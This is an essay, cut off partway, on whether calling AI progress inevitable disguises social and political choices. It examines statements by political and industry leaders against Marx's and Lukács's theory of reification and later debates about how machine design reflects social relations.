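# Does calling AI progress inevitable hide social choices? The Marxist critique of reification and its limits

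## What it means to say that AI progress is inevitable

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work people otherwise need thought to do, such as translating, programming or diagnosing disease. Its abilities have grown quickly since the early 2020s, and many of the people who build it, pay for it or write laws about it describe that growth as unstoppable. Historians and sociologists of technology have distrusted such claims for decades. Marxists distrust them too, and have a theory about where they come from. The people who make these claims mean rather different things by them, so it helps to look at some actual statements before judging the dispute.

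In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then leaders of OpenAI, gave two reasons for building superintelligence. They meant future systems far more capable than even artificial general intelligence, which is roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work. They believed the technology would make the world much better, and that "it would be unintuitively risky and difficult to stop the creation of superintelligence". They argued that the rewards are enormous, the cost of building it falls every year, more and more groups are trying, and it is "inherently part of the technological path we are on". They said stopping it would take something like worldwide surveillance, and even that might fail.

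On 23 July 2025, President Donald Trump launched a plan to speed up permits for data centres. He told an audience from the AI industry that AI could not be stopped: "We can't stop it. We can't stop it with politics," nor with "foolish rules", according to Michigan Public's *Trump says fewer regulations needed to win the AI race* (2025). Warning against foolish rules makes sense only if rules could stop AI, so Trump's "can't" reads most naturally as "mustn't", as when a parent tells a child "you can't go out dressed like that".

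In *AI in Australia's interests*, a speech at the University of Sydney in July 2026, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that no government could "turn back the clock, or press pause". He immediately added that Australians were not powerless, since they could still decide how AI would change their economy.

Critics answer that statements like these pass off social arrangements as technical facts. Companies decide to race, investors decide what to fund, and governments decide what to permit, but people who call AI progress inevitable leave these actors out and describe the technology as moving by itself. The political analyst Amy Remeikis, replying to Albanese in The New Daily's *‘AI with a little boxing kangaroo sticker’* (2026), called the inevitability of AI a fallacy and thought that the way people talk about AI shows who holds control. Marxists trace the habit to reification, the process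 by which a relation between people comes to appear, and to work in practice, as a property or law of things. They object that the speaker has misidentified the cause, and that listeners who accept this will look for remedies in the wrong place. A critic can make this objection without believing that AI progress will stop or would be easy to stop.

### Slowing, shaping and refusing

Most of the argument concerns frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the work of building stronger ones. Such a model is a very large set of numbers. Training adjusts the numbers, a little at a time, until the model predicts its data well and performs the tasks its developers reward. The total amount of arithmetic this takes is the training compute, which is roughly the number of chips, times the operations each chip performs per second, times the length of the run in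 seconds. For example, ten thousand chips that each sustain 10^15 operations a second would perform about 9 × 10^25 operations in a hundred days.

Training compute matters politically because it is physical. Chips on that scale fill buildings and draw a great deal of power, so only a few organisations can afford them and outsiders can notice them. OpenAI suggested in 2023 that tracking compute and energy use might make an international inspection agency for superintelligence workable. Albanese similarly argued that because AI needs land, energy and computing power, a national government that controls access to these can set terms.

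Development includes training a model. Deployment is putting the trained model to use, as when a hospital buys it, an employer installs it, or a teenager opens an app. The same company often does both, but different people can refuse at each stage. This distinction helps separate three claims that people often conflate: that nobody can slow AI development, that nobody can shape AI into another form, and that nobody can refuse to use it.

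The claim that AI cannot be slowed concerns the pace of work at the frontier. OpenAI's post, though often cited for this claim, is poor evidence for it. The post called stopping superintelligence "difficult", which The Independent's headline, *ChatGPT creator says AI ‘superintelligence’ is impossible to stop*, changed to "impossible". Earlier, the post had also suggested that the leading developers might agree, with a new organisation backing the agreement, to limit the growth of AI capability at the frontier to a certain rate per year. OpenAI therefore did not think slowing was out of the question. Its proposal is an early version of what people now call pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of capabilities without halting it, so that safety work can keep up.

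In September 2026 the US senator Bernie Sanders unveiled a bill to ban superintelligence and to pause advanced AI development until new federal safety rules are in place, according to Fortune's *It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down'* (2026). The bill shows that the claim that AI progress can't be slowed is a contested political judgement, which lawmakers can disagree about as they do about taxes. A pause might still not hold, especially under a president who rejects such limits.

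"Shaping" is the vaguest of the three words. Much of what Albanese meant by it concerned the conditions around AI. Large data centres would have to pay for their own grid connection and put at least as much energy into the grid as they take out, and no company could train AI on Australian books or music without the artist's control. He also wanted Australians to design and build AI themselves. But rules about the conditions around AI can leave the models exactly as some company in California made them. A stronger kind of shaping would change what developers train AI to do, who owns it, whose work it replaces and whose it assists. In the New Daily column, Remeikis jokes that "AI in Australia's interests" is the same AI with a boxing kangaroo stuck on it. That is a little unfair to the copyright rule, which would alter what goes into a model, but it is right to ask anyone who promises to shape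 AI whether the AI itself would be different.

The claim about refusal concerns deployment. A typical example is CRN's trade report *Cisco AI Summit 2026* (2026), according to which chief executives confirmed that AI is entering "a phase of inevitable integration" into business. The phrase is the reporter's, and it does not specify who would do the integrating. This matters because the power to refuse is very uneven. A clerk usually cannot refuse a system the employer has installed, and so encounters it as a fact about technology. But the employer chose to buy it, and the state could have forbidden the purchase.

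Albanese himself gave an example of refusal. He recalled that when his government announced a ban on social media for children under 16, people told him it was too late to act and the ban would be too hard to implement. By his count, more than twenty countries have since adopted age restrictions or are doing so. Albanese was praising his own policy, and the spread of these laws doesn't show that they work. But it is evidence that governments are willing to restrict parts of a technology even after it has entered daily life.

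Any of these claims can be true while another is false. If all frontier training stopped tomorrow, the models already in use would keep working, and a clerk would be no freer to refuse them. A university could still return to handwritten exams, as some have, even if training sped up. Showing that one kind of control is out of reach therefore does little to show that the others are, and a speaker who moves from "we cannot pause" to "you must adopt" still needs an argument for the second claim.

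### Four senses of "inevitable"

The word "inevitable" has at least four meanings. Sometimes it means that nature has fixed a result and whoever looks will find it. For example, anyone who freezes water will find that it expands. Parts of AI look like this. If a model's error falls in a regular way as training compute grows, then rival teams in different countries should find the same regularity. But the existence of a result does not determine when anyone will pay for the experiment, or whether anyone will, and frontier experiments are very expensive. OpenAI uses this sense of the word, without arguing for it, when it refers to "the technological path we are on." The other considerations in the post are about rewards, costs and the number of competitors.

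In a second sense, called conditional necessity, a thing is bound to happen under certain arrangements, such as competition, that could themselves change. If all the shops on a street close on Sundays and then one opens, it takes the others' customers, and within a year they are all open, including those whose owners would rather be at home. None of the owners could hold out for long, but a Sunday closing law would have changed the result.

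Allan Dafoe, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gave the general form of the argument in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation. He accepts the old reply to people who think technology rules us, which is that technology merely opens a door, but adds that "it's military economic competition that forces us through". If one group gains an advantage from a technology, its rivals come under pressure until they adopt it too or lose their resources to that group.

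Trump's case against limits has the same form, but with China as the only rival. Edelson reports in *Battle over AI escalates and Trump attacks those demanding restrictions* (2026) that in posts of 14 September 2026 Trump dismissed calls for restrictions, including one from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and stressed the race with China: "Whoever wins AI — wins!" He also begged his readers not to kill the golden goose, which implies that AI progress can be stopped. His argument is that slowing it would sacrifice too much, and it deserves an answer on those terms.

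Competition of this kind also depends partly on what rivals believe about each other. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) recalls the letter that Albert Einstein sent to President Roosevelt in August 1939 about the prospect of atomic weapons. The letter helped start the Manhattan Project, which aimed to build the bomb before Germany did, but the Germans never mounted a sustained effort. So the competition Dafoe describes forced the Americans to act even though their rival was barely competing. It is fair to reply that the Americans had no way of knowing this, but then the remedy is better knowledge of one's rivals, which governments can work on.

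In a third sense, "inevitable" means hard to reverse once under way. Which side of the road a country drives on is arbitrary at first but hard to change later. Sweden switched in 1967, after years of preparation. Héder (2021), in *AI and the resurrection of Technological Determinism*, calls this technological lock-in, the ability of a limited set of actors to force later generations onto a certain path. Héder thinks digital technology is especially prone to it because copying software costs almost nothing, and AI more so because it can be both software and an autonomous agent. Albanese relied on this sense when he warned that Australia could not reopen negotiations after companies "have built whatever they want, wherever they want". Difficulty of this sort is a reason to decide early rather than to resign oneself.

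Finally, "inevitable" can be a slogan that people use to make the claim true, as when an estate agent tells a hesitant buyer that the flat will be gone by tonight. MIT Technology Review's *Prophets of Inevitability* (1998) made this point about the technology forecasters of the 1990s, who stood to gain lecture fees and book contracts by announcing a fixed future. Its larger concern was that if everyone thinks a trend is inescapable, nobody tries to resist it, and it probably becomes so. Dotson (2015) adds that people also learn which technologies to regard as unavoidable from the constraints they live under, not only from salesmen.

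A claim that AI progress is inevitable may still be true even if the person making it has a motive to say so. In *Allan Dafoe on why technology is unstoppable*, Dafoe responded to critics who complain that describing general AI as foreordained deprives citizens of agency. He replied that a naive model of what is possible badly serves groups who want to shape history, and that they do better to put their energy where it will have lasting effect. That seems right, but it depends on whether the model of what is possible is correct, and on whether its author treats the arrangements that produce the competition as things people might change.

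### Technological determinism

Much of this talk rests on what academics call technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and shapes society more than society shapes it. People can hold either half of this view without the other. Someone may think that inventions follow one another in a fixed order but have modest effects, or that a handful of rich men chose to build AI but that it will radically change everyone's life.

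Around 1990 the political scientist Bruce Bimber sorted determinist arguments into three kinds. Normative accounts say that technology escapes political control when people let efficiency and productivity stand in for debate about values. Nomological, or law-based, accounts say that the past and the laws of nature allow only one technological future, to which society has to adapt. Unintended-consequences accounts point to effects of inventions that nobody foresaw. Bimber thought that only nomological accounts deserved to be called determinist, because normative accounts locate the cause in human attitudes and unforeseen effects suggest that the future is uncertain rather than fixed.

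Few people defend nomological determinism outright, which is one reason accusing someone of it rarely settles anything. Sally Wyatt, a scholar of science and technology, offers a more useful classification in *Technological determinism is dead; Long live technological determinism* (2008), based on what people do with the idea. Employers and politicians use it to justify decisions such as layoffs (justificatory determinism). Some writers use it to describe how technology and society develop (descriptive). Some researchers use it as a method, starting from the available machines to explain a social change (methodological). Others, following Bimber, apply it to technology that has grown so large and complex that nobody is accountable for it any more (normative). Wyatt objects, in a passage that appears on STS Infrastructures' *What three (or more) quotes capture the critical import of the text?*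 (2019), that determinism "leaves no space for human choice or intervention" and so absolves people of responsibility for what they make.

OpenAI's 2023 post fits the justificatory kind well, because it cites the difficulty of stopping superintelligence to explain why the company is building it. But if others would build it anyway, that is at best a reason to think that OpenAI would achieve little by abstaining. It is a reason to build only if we also assume that it is better if OpenAI builds superintelligence than if its rivals do, which the post doesn't state.

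Critics of AI can be determinists too. The researcher danah boyd (2024), in *Resisting Deterministic Thinking*, defines determinism as the form "if x, then y", and finds it as much in the prediction that social media will destroy democracy as in the promise that it will connect the world. Technology and Society accuses Sanders of determinism, citing a lecture of October 2025 in which he spoke of AI's transformative impact as something everybody agrees on. The article even asks whether he suffers from false consciousness, the Marxist term for being unaware of the real motives behind one's own thinking. The charge of determinism fits at most half of the definition. Sanders did treat AI as a powerful cause of social change, but he did not treat it as beyond human control. In the same lecture he called for a 32-hour week without loss of pay and for higher taxes on the rich, and within a year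 he had a bill to stop superintelligence altogether.

Instead of determinism, boyd recommends thinking in probabilities. "The counter to determinism is not indeterminism," she writes, since some futures are more likely than others, and a new technology makes some easier to reach and others harder. A pessimist can accept this and still argue, with evidence, that continued frontier development is very likely given the present companies, investors and rival governments. The strict claim that development is inevitable, meaning that it will happen whatever people decide, needs different evidence, because it has to cover the cases in which those companies, investors and governments decide differently.

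## Reification in Marx and Lukács

Self-interest or carelessness is enough to explain why many speeches about inevitable technology leave out the people who make the decisions. Marxists add that in a market economy we really do encounter other people's decisions as facts about things, so even an honest and careful observer easily loses sight of the people. Karl Marx made this argument about prices, and the Hungarian philosopher Georg Lukács (1885–1971) extended it to most of modern life.

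### Linen and coats

In *Capital Volume One* (1867), Marx starts from a trade of 20 yards of linen for one coat and asks what the two have in common that makes them equal. He answers that both are products of labour, and that a product's value is the time people of average skill, with the usual equipment, need to make it. He calls this socially necessary labour time. Suppose, leaving materials aside, that 20 yards of linen take ten hours to weave and a coat takes ten hours to sew. The exchange rate will then settle at 20 yards per coat. If a coat traded for 30 yards, weavers would be giving fifteen hours' work for ten, and some would take up tailoring, making linen scarcer and coats more plentiful until the rate returned to 20 yards.

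Once linen has exchanged for other goods at the same ratio for a few years, the ratio looks like a property of linen. Marx writes that a ton of iron and two ounces of gold come to seem equal in value as naturally as a pound of iron and a pound of gold seem equal in weight. Weight is a physical property that anyone can measure with a scale, but Marx notes that no chemist has ever found exchange value in a pearl.

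Marx estimates that the power loom roughly halved the labour needed to turn yarn into cloth in England. Hand-loom weavers took as long as before, but an hour of their work now counted as only half an hour. In the example, 20 yards of linen now need five hours instead of ten, so a coat exchanges for 40 yards. A hand-loom weaver who still spends ten hours on 20 yards can now exchange them for only half a coat. His linen is the same, but it is worth less because people he has never met have started to make theirs differently. He sees only the price, so it seems to him that linen has become cheap through a natural process.

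Commodity fetishism is Marx's account of how the social relations of producers appear as the value of their products. He borrowed the word "fetishism" from religion, where people treat figures of their own invention as independent beings with power over them. In his view, commodity fetishism arises because producers work separately and come into contact only when they exchange their products. A serf who works on the lord's land, by contrast, knows that his labour goes to the lord. He is worse off than a weaver who produces for exchange, but he is not mystified. Marx draws a political parallel in a footnote. A man is king only because others behave as his subjects, but they imagine that they are subjects because he is king.

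Marx denies that the weaver is making a mistake he could correct by reading *Capital*. When relations between producers appear as relations between things, he says, they appear "as what they really are", because in a market producers do relate to one another through their products. Just as the air stayed the same after chemists discovered the gases in it, a weaver who understands prices perfectly still gets half a coat. His loss is a conditional necessity, since it depends on competition between private producers.

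Most economists have since dropped the labour theory of value. They point out that goods on sale have other things in common besides labour, such as being scarce and wanted, and explain prices by supply and demand. This seriously undermines Marx's account of why the figure is 20, and his view that the relation behind a price is above all one between workers. It does much less damage to his point about fetishism. On the modern account, the price of linen still depends on what many people own, want and can do, and can't be found by chemical analysis of the cloth. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Georg [György] Lukács*, Lukács thought that being a Marxist meant keeping to Marx's method and did not depend on the truth of Marx's economics.

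### From the commodity to the factory, the court and the office

Marx used the idea of reification (from the Latin *res*, "thing") without making the word a technical term. In "Reification and the Consciousness of the Proletariat", the central essay of *History & Class Consciousness*, Lukács (1923) describes how relations between people acquire a "phantom objectivity", an independence so complete and apparently rational that it hides the people in them.

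Markets are ancient, but Lukács thinks they changed in kind when most people came to live by selling their ability to work. A medieval village fed itself and traded only its surplus, whereas a modern worker sells hours of his own life, which have a price like any other commodity.

Reification is clearest in the factory. Lukács had in mind Taylorism, the practice of splitting a job into small movements and timing each, which the American engineer Frederick Taylor promoted. The time for a task starts as an average of how long people take. Managers then make it a quota, and the worker encounters it as a fixed fact that was there before he arrived. His habits, moods and particular skills now count only as sources of error. He tends a process that would run the same way with someone else in his place. Lukács calls the resulting attitude "contemplative" because the worker watches a system that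 operates by its own laws and adapts himself to it.

Lukács then finds the same attitude outside the factory. Firms that plan years ahead need predictable courts, and he quotes the sociologist Max Weber's description of the modern judge as a kind of vending machine that takes in files and fees and delivers a judgment with reasons. Officials learn to treat strict submission to the rules as a matter of honour. Journalists, whom Lukács treats with special contempt, sell their own temperament and opinions. Economists find exact laws for parts of the economy and are then baffled by a crisis in the economy as a whole, which no one has planned.

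According to Lukács, the entrepreneur who faces a given trend in machinery and the technologist who asks what would be profitable given the state of science differ from the machine-minder only in degree. They work out what the laws will do and position themselves accordingly, as an insurer works out how many houses will burn. Lukács can call this stance contemplative even though capitalism changes constantly because, as Katherina Kinzel (2026) argues in *Reification, Abstraction, Idealism*, he distinguishes change that people bring about on purpose from change that happens to them, however busy they are. A trader who shouts all day on the floor of an exchange is contemplative in this sense, since he never asks whether there should be an exchange.

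Lukács claims that people in a society based on exchange learn to see the whole world on the model of the commodity, as separate, measurable facts governed by laws that nobody made. Kinzel also warns against reading this as a claim that capitalists put everything up for sale. A judge's rulings, for example, can fit the model without being for sale.

Lukács calls the result second nature, meaning social institutions that confront people as if they were laws of nature. He quotes Marx's remark that people come to think money yields interest as a pear tree bears pears. Another passage he quotes from Marx, about rent, offers a useful way to check whether something belongs to first nature or second. If landlords were abolished, a field would be as fertile as before but nobody would collect rent on it, so rent belongs to second nature.

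### Why Lukács thought people could get out

Lukács holds that an individual acting alone cannot remove reification. The individual faces a ready-made world and can only accept or reject it, and rejecting it inwardly does not change it. A class acting together can change it, and he thinks the working class has both the motive and the means to see what needs changing.

Lukács's argument rests on the position of workers, not on any greater intelligence or virtue. Employers and workers face the same reified world, but the employer signs contracts and opens plants, so he feels in charge. The worker has less room for that illusion. Lukács says that longer hours are a larger quantity in a calculation to the employer, but to the worker they are a change in his whole physical and mental life. So the worker has reason to notice that a figure that looks like a property of the production process is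 really a relation between him and somebody else.

Lukács takes his best example, the length of the working day, from Marx. The employer, having bought a day's labour, claims a buyer's right to make the day as long as he can, while the worker claims a seller's right not to wear out what he sells. The laws of exchange don't settle whether the day should be ten hours or fourteen. "Between equal rights force decides," Lukács quotes, and the history of the working day is a history of struggle between the two classes. Each mill owner could truthfully say that he would go under if he alone cut hours. A limit on everyone's hours would remove that disadvantage, but, like the Sunday closing law, it was not something one owner could enact.

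Lukács writes that exposing the fiction, however thoroughly, cannot abolish it in practice, and that no single act will remove reification in all its forms. Even a workers' seizure of power would be only a stage. He also harshly criticized the social democrats of his day, who he thought submitted to economic laws as though to fate and put their hopes in an ideal of the state. He believed that change would come only through the workers' own free action.

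Lukács's belief in the special mission of the working class is the part of his theory that has aged worst. The revolution he hoped for in Western Europe never came, and he had already offered an explanation that makes his claim very hard to refute. He distinguished what workers actually think from what they would think if they fully understood their position, and he gave the communist party the job of closing the gap. This allows a theorist to dismiss whatever workers say by appealing to what they would think. But one can give up the special mission and keep the more modest point that people acting together may be able to change an arrangement that no individual can alter. The philosopher Andrew Feenberg does roughly this in *The “New” Lukács* when he looks to movements in medicine, urban affairs and the environment.

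### A test for reification

Lukács provides no checklist, but his essay contains the makings of one. A claim or a way of seeing involves reification if four conditions hold:

1. There is a relation between people, such as who works for whom, who owns what, or who competes with whom.
2. The relation appears as a property of a thing, or as a law that things obey.
3. Everyday practice, such as buying, selling or working to a quota, keeps producing the appearance, whether or not anyone asserts it.
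4. The appearance makes people passive: they calculate and adapt within the arrangement but do not try to change it.

The price of linen easily meets the first three conditions. Passivity is less certain, because it is a claim about how people behave, and Lukács describes it vividly but offers little evidence. Tenants who campaign for rent control, for example, do not see rent as a natural property of land. It is safer to treat passivity as a tendency and check for it in each case.

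The test separates reification from several things that resemble it, including propaganda. Suppose a government seizes a province's grain and blames the famine on drought. A relation between rulers and farmers now appears as weather, and the farmers may well resign themselves to it. But this appearance depends on official lies, so a reporter could destroy it by exposing them. By contrast, a reporter who exposed the workings of the linen market would leave the weaver as poor as before.

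Hype exaggerates what a product can do. A company that promises its software will replace every accountant by spring may be making an absurd claim, but it need not be disguising a social relation, and it wants customers to hurry rather than resign themselves. Hype and reification can still work together. If every accounting firm already feels it must buy whatever its rivals buy, a salesman who calls the purchase inevitable is exaggerating something the firms' own conduct has made partly true.

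Not every abstraction is a reification. A census-taker who records 212 households ignores nearly everything about the people in them, but this does no harm. The average time a task takes is also harmless as long as it is only an average. It becomes reified when managers pay by it, workers race against it, and everyone speaks of "the time the job takes" as if the job itself determined the number.

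The last related concept is the making of objects as such, which philosophers call objectification. A carpenter makes a table, which then exists independently of him, and he can bump into it. Written laws and languages are also human products that outlast their makers and constrain them. Objectification need not hide anything. The table's hardness really is a property of the table, and a statute that citizens know they can repeal still looks like something people made.

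### Objections

Many critics have accused Lukács of idealism, meaning that he gives consciousness the leading part in history. The historian Gareth Stedman Jones, in *The Marxism of the Early Lukács* (1971), took reification to be a matter of how relations between people appear. He argued that if it is only an appearance in people's minds, a change of mind could end it, and Lukács need not study the institutions that hold a ruling class in place, such as schools, churches, parties and above all the state. Theodor Adorno, the Frankfurt School philosopher, argued that Lukács confused reification with objectivity itself, and so resented anything in the world that human beings had not made. Lukács invites these criticisms in places, as when he writes that the act of consciousness "overthrows the objective form of its object".

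Lukács also writes the opposite, that the reified forms are "by no means merely modes of thought" and that to abolish them people must change the actual forms of social life. Feenberg builds on passages like this to read reification as a pattern in the whole culture, including its machines and organisations. He complains that the English translation obscured the point by turning "forms of objectivity", meaning ways of being an object, into the vague "objective forms".

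Kinzel reaches a mixed verdict on whether Lukács is an idealist. She finds two idealist vocabularies in the book, which serve different purposes. One comes from Immanuel Kant, who held that the mind supplies the forms of experience, such as cause and quantity, while the senses supply the content. Lukács uses this language to describe capitalism, in which the form (so many hours, so many pounds) has become separated from the content (this person's weaving). Kinzel thinks this is harmless because, for Lukács, a historical society supplies the forms, not a timeless mind. He remains a materialist as long as he explains thought by social reality.

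Kinzel does find a problem with the other vocabulary, which comes from G. W. F. Hegel. Lukács took from Hegel the demand that theory and practice, and consciousness and being, should form a unity. When he writes about political organisation, he recognises that workers disagree, that parties fail, and that unity is hard to build and easy to lose. But he then treats all these divisions as parts of one developing process, as though it had been leading to unity all along. His defenders, including Feenberg, reply that he treats political action as dependent on circumstances and liable to setbacks. Kinzel agrees, but thinks the Hegelian language keeps him from following the thought through. If she is right, and the textual evidence seems to support her, the objection applies to his account of how reification ends. It leaves largely intact his account of what reification is, which is all the four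 conditions above need.

Lukács became the most famous critic of his own *History and Class Consciousness*. The party condemned the book soon after publication, and he publicly retracted its views in the 1930s, while living in Moscow. When he allowed the essays to be republished, Lukács (1967) described them in *Preface to the New Edition, 1967* as experiments from his apprenticeship in Marxism. Lucero-Montaño, in *Lukács's 1967 Preface to History and Class Consciousness*, recounts that he admitted a "fundamental and crude error". He had treated objectification as the problem to be overcome, although it is "a phenomenon that cannot be eliminated from human life in society". People can't live together without making things, rules and institutions that stand apart from them. According to Baehrens, in *Preface to the New Edition (1967)*, Lukács's later work on the young Hegel had led him to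 rethink how objectification, alienation, reification and fetishism are related.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers several of Lukács's 1967 self-criticisms unjustified and externally motivated. That suspicion is reasonable given his history of recantation, although by the 1960s he was openly criticising Stalinism. Whatever his motives, he was right about objectification. If every product that becomes independent of its maker were reified, we could end reification only by giving up tools and laws. It is better to distinguish objectification from reification, as the example of the carpenter's table does, and to reserve "reification" for cases in which a relation between people is mistaken for something else.

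Lukács's account of nature is harder to make consistent. He allows that the process that dissolves reified institutions leaves nature more or less untouched, and he separates the dialectics of nature from those of society. Yet he also says that the growth of knowledge about nature is a social phenomenon. Critics have therefore accused him both of making nature a mere construction and of cutting it off from history. The check on rent and fertility works well for a field, where the two are easy to separate, but less well for a machine, which obeys physical laws and whose design may also reflect its owner's purposes.

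In a short book published in the 2000s, Axel Honneth, a later Frankfurt School philosopher, reworked reification without Hegel's grand subject or the economics. He describes it as a kind of forgetting, in which we lose our prior sense of other people as people and treat them as objects to observe or use. His example is a tennis player so intent on winning that she forgets her opponent is her best friend. He denies that buying and selling are enough to reify people, since buyers and sellers still recognise each other's legal rights. Honneth's version explains cruelty and coldness well, but it fits claims of inevitability poorly. Two rival executives may fully recognise each other, and even be friends, and still each believe that competition leaves them no choice.

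## How a machine's design can embody a social choice

If people stopped trading, linen would no longer have a price, but a power loom could still weave. Machines therefore seem to be governed by physics and to fall outside the second nature that Lukács described. Marxists have argued about this for more than a century, partly because Karl Marx's own writings support both sides.

### Marx's two views of machinery

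In *The Poverty of Philosophy* (1847), Marx wrote that the hand-mill "gives you society with the feudal lord" and the steam-mill a society with the industrial capitalist. The historian Merritt Roe Smith (1994), in *Does Technology Drive History?*, credits this remark with launching the modern debate on technological determinism. The remark is doubtful as history. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie (1984), in *Marx and the Machine*, cites the medievalist Marc Bloch, whose work suggests that feudal lords tried to suppress hand-mills in favor of central water mills, where it was easier to make peasants pay dues. The lords' power therefore seems to have shaped the choice of mill more than the reverse.

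Marx put the idea more carefully in a preface of 1859. People enter into relations of production, such as that between a workshop's owner and its wage workers. Marx writes that these relations are "appropriate to" a given stage of the productive forces. As the forces develop, he argues, the relations begin to hold them back, and a period of social revolution follows.

The philosopher G. A. Cohen gave the best-known defence of a determinist reading of Marx in *Karl Marx's Theory of History* (1978). Cohen argues that the productive forces tend to grow throughout history, because people face scarcity and are rational and inventive enough to reduce it, and that the level of these forces explains which relations of production a society has. An obvious objection is that the relations also affect the forces, since competing capitalists improve their methods faster than guilds did. Cohen accepts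 this and accounts for it with functional explanation, which explains a thing by what it does. For example, birds have hollow bones because hollow bones help them fly. Similarly, Cohen thinks capitalism arose and lasted because at a certain stage it did most to develop production.

Biologists can add that natural selection weeded out birds with heavier bones. Cohen had no equally good mechanism for societies, as the political theorist Jon Elster objected. Cohen replied that we can have evidence for a functional explanation before we know the mechanism, as people did with animals before Darwin. But even if Cohen is right, his theory concerns how productive a society is, not how its machines are designed. If two lathes cut equally well, the theory gives no reason to expect one rather than the other.

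MacKenzie thinks Marx's general statements are too ambiguous to settle the matter, partly because the "forces" include human skill and knowledge. He notes that even William Shaw, who reads Marx as a determinist in *The Handmill Gives You the Feudal Lord*, concedes that "technological" determinism is a slight misnomer for the view. Rather than answer Cohen point by point, MacKenzie turns to *Capital*, where Marx discusses machinery at length.

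Marx begins that story with weavers who become poor and have to work for a merchant, whereas a determinist would begin it with an invention. The merchant owns the loom, the yarn and the cloth, but the weavers weave as they always did, often at home. They keep irregular hours, and some of them pocket yarn. Employers later gather workers under one roof, where they can watch them, and divide up the work, until as many as ninety-two specialists handle a wire before it becomes a needle. A specialist can't easily set up in business alone, but his employer still needs his skill, and he can use that to resist. The machine comes in only after this, and it does with its tools what the worker used to do with his. Marx thought that someone could write a history of inventions since 1830 that served only to give employers "weapons against working-class revolt".

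MacKenzie concludes that in *Capital* social relations shape technology more than technology shapes them. That seems right, though Cohen could accept most of it, since he also expects capitalism to lead to new machines. The evidence for Marx's account is weaker. Marx relied on Andrew Ure, an enthusiast for the factory system, who predicted that an automatic spinning machine called the self-acting mule would restore order among the workers. Ure's prediction is good evidence of what employers hoped for, but William Lazonick's research, which MacKenzie cites, found that the spinners of Lancashire kept their jobs on the new machines, built a strong union and won standard wage lists.

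MacKenzie also found that Marx never clearly answered whether capitalism shapes how machines are built. Employers may speed up mechanisation to weaken their workers without influencing the machines' design. Marx sometimes praises workers for learning to blame the employer's use of the machine rather than the machine itself. Elsewhere he writes that capitalism has its own form of production "at the technological level too".

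### Marcuse, Habermas and Feenberg

Herbert Marcuse, a philosopher of the Frankfurt School, argued in *One-Dimensional Man* (1964) that advanced industrial society absorbs its opponents until they can hardly imagine living differently. His former student Andrew Feenberg writes in *The “New” Lukács* that Marcuse thought this condition went beyond ideology and extended into the technology of capitalism. Marcuse held that the aim of controlling nature and people enters technical thinking before anyone uses a machine, so a free society would need a different kind of science and technology. He said little about what these would look like.

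Jürgen Habermas replied to Marcuse in "Technology and Science as 'Ideology'" (1968), an essay for Marcuse's seventieth birthday. He argued that tools take over and extend what our limbs, senses and brains do when we work, and that there is no alternative to this sort of technology as long as human beings have to work to live. He distinguished work, where we look for effective means to an end, from interaction, where we agree on norms for living together. He saw a danger in officials treating questions about norms as questions about means, because citizens then lose their say in them. Habermas thought that a belief in self-propelled technical progress helped to justify this, because if progress determines what society must do, citizens can vote only on which managers should do it.

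Habermas's objection that there is no alternative to technology in general is a good one against Marcuse's most sweeping claims, since nobody has shown what a non-capitalist arithmetic would be. But even if Habermas is right, there can be many alternatives to a particular machine, and factories replace their machines every few decades.

Feenberg argues that technical criteria, such as whether a device works and how efficiently, usually leave several workable designs open, and that the interests of influential groups help determine the choice among them. One of his examples is the steamboat boiler. For decades boilers on American rivers exploded and killed passengers, while shipowners resisted the expense of safer ones. In 1852 Congress imposed stricter standards. Engineers came to regard safety as part of what makes a proper boiler, and few people today would call it a political compromise.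 Feenberg calls the values built into a design in this way its technical code.

Feenberg's claim is only about what is usually true. Some designs are better than their rivals on every count, and his argument doesn't tell us which ones, so someone has to look at each case. A change of owner also doesn't necessarily change the design. Feenberg thinks that every modern society needs some form of technical rationalisation, and that the Soviet version took even less account of the lives it organised than the capitalist one did.

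### The word "technology"

Leo Marx's *Technology* (2010) offers one reason people overlook such choices. Through most of the nineteenth century, English speakers talked about machines, inventions or the "mechanic arts", and "technology" was a rare word for the study of them. The historian Arnold Toynbee lectured on the Industrial Revolution in 1880–81 without using the word, and the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* still had no entry for it in 1911.

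The older words suited a spinning jenny but did not suit a railway very well, because a railway needs track, stations, a corporation with a lot of capital, a trained workforce and standard time zones as well as locomotives. Leo Marx thinks "technology" caught on because people needed a name for systems like this. But when people hear the word, they picture the locomotive. The name of a whole business, including its owners and employees, thus calls to mind a thing, which Leo Marx identifies as reification in Lukács's sense.

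He also objects to making technology the subject of active verbs, writing that "technology, as such, makes nothing happen." His example is the common claim that the cotton-picking machine transformed Southern agriculture and set off the migration of black farm workers to Northern cities. This claim draws attention away from the economic and political relations between those workers and the people who owned the land and the machines.

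The objection to making a machine the subject of a sentence goes too far if it is treated as a rule of grammar. "The flood destroyed the bridge" hides nobody, and a machine that picks cotton more cheaply than people can does change what landowners will do. A sentence about the machine's effects misleads only if readers never ask who bought the machines and what happened to the people who had picked by hand. Leo Marx's stronger point concerns law, which better grammar would not change. Most technologies in a capitalist economy are private property, so owners and managers make the important decisions about them, out of public view.

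### Two ways to automate a machine tool

The American historian David Noble tried to show in detail how social relations enter a design, using the case of the automatic machine tool. He described it first in an essay and then in a 1984 book.

A machine tool, such as a lathe or a milling machine, cuts metal into parts. In 1945 a skilled machinist ran it with cranks and levers, guided by what he saw, heard and felt. Machine tools usually make small batches of many different parts, so an automatic one had to switch easily between jobs. Wartime work on aiming guns had produced motors that followed electrical signals accurately. According to Noble's *Social Choice in Machine Design* (1979), the difficulty was getting the instructions onto a tape.

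In 1946 and 1947, General Electric (GE), the Gisholt company and a few smaller firms developed record-playback, a way to automate machine tools. A machinist made the first part by hand while the equipment recorded the machine's movements on magnetic tape. Playing back the tape made the machine repeat those movements to produce more parts. In *Forces of Production*, Noble (2011) compares this to the early twentieth-century pianos that recorded a performance and then reproduced it, including the pianist's touch. Kurt Vonnegut, then a publicist at GE, saw a record-playback lathe and put it into his novel *Player Piano*.

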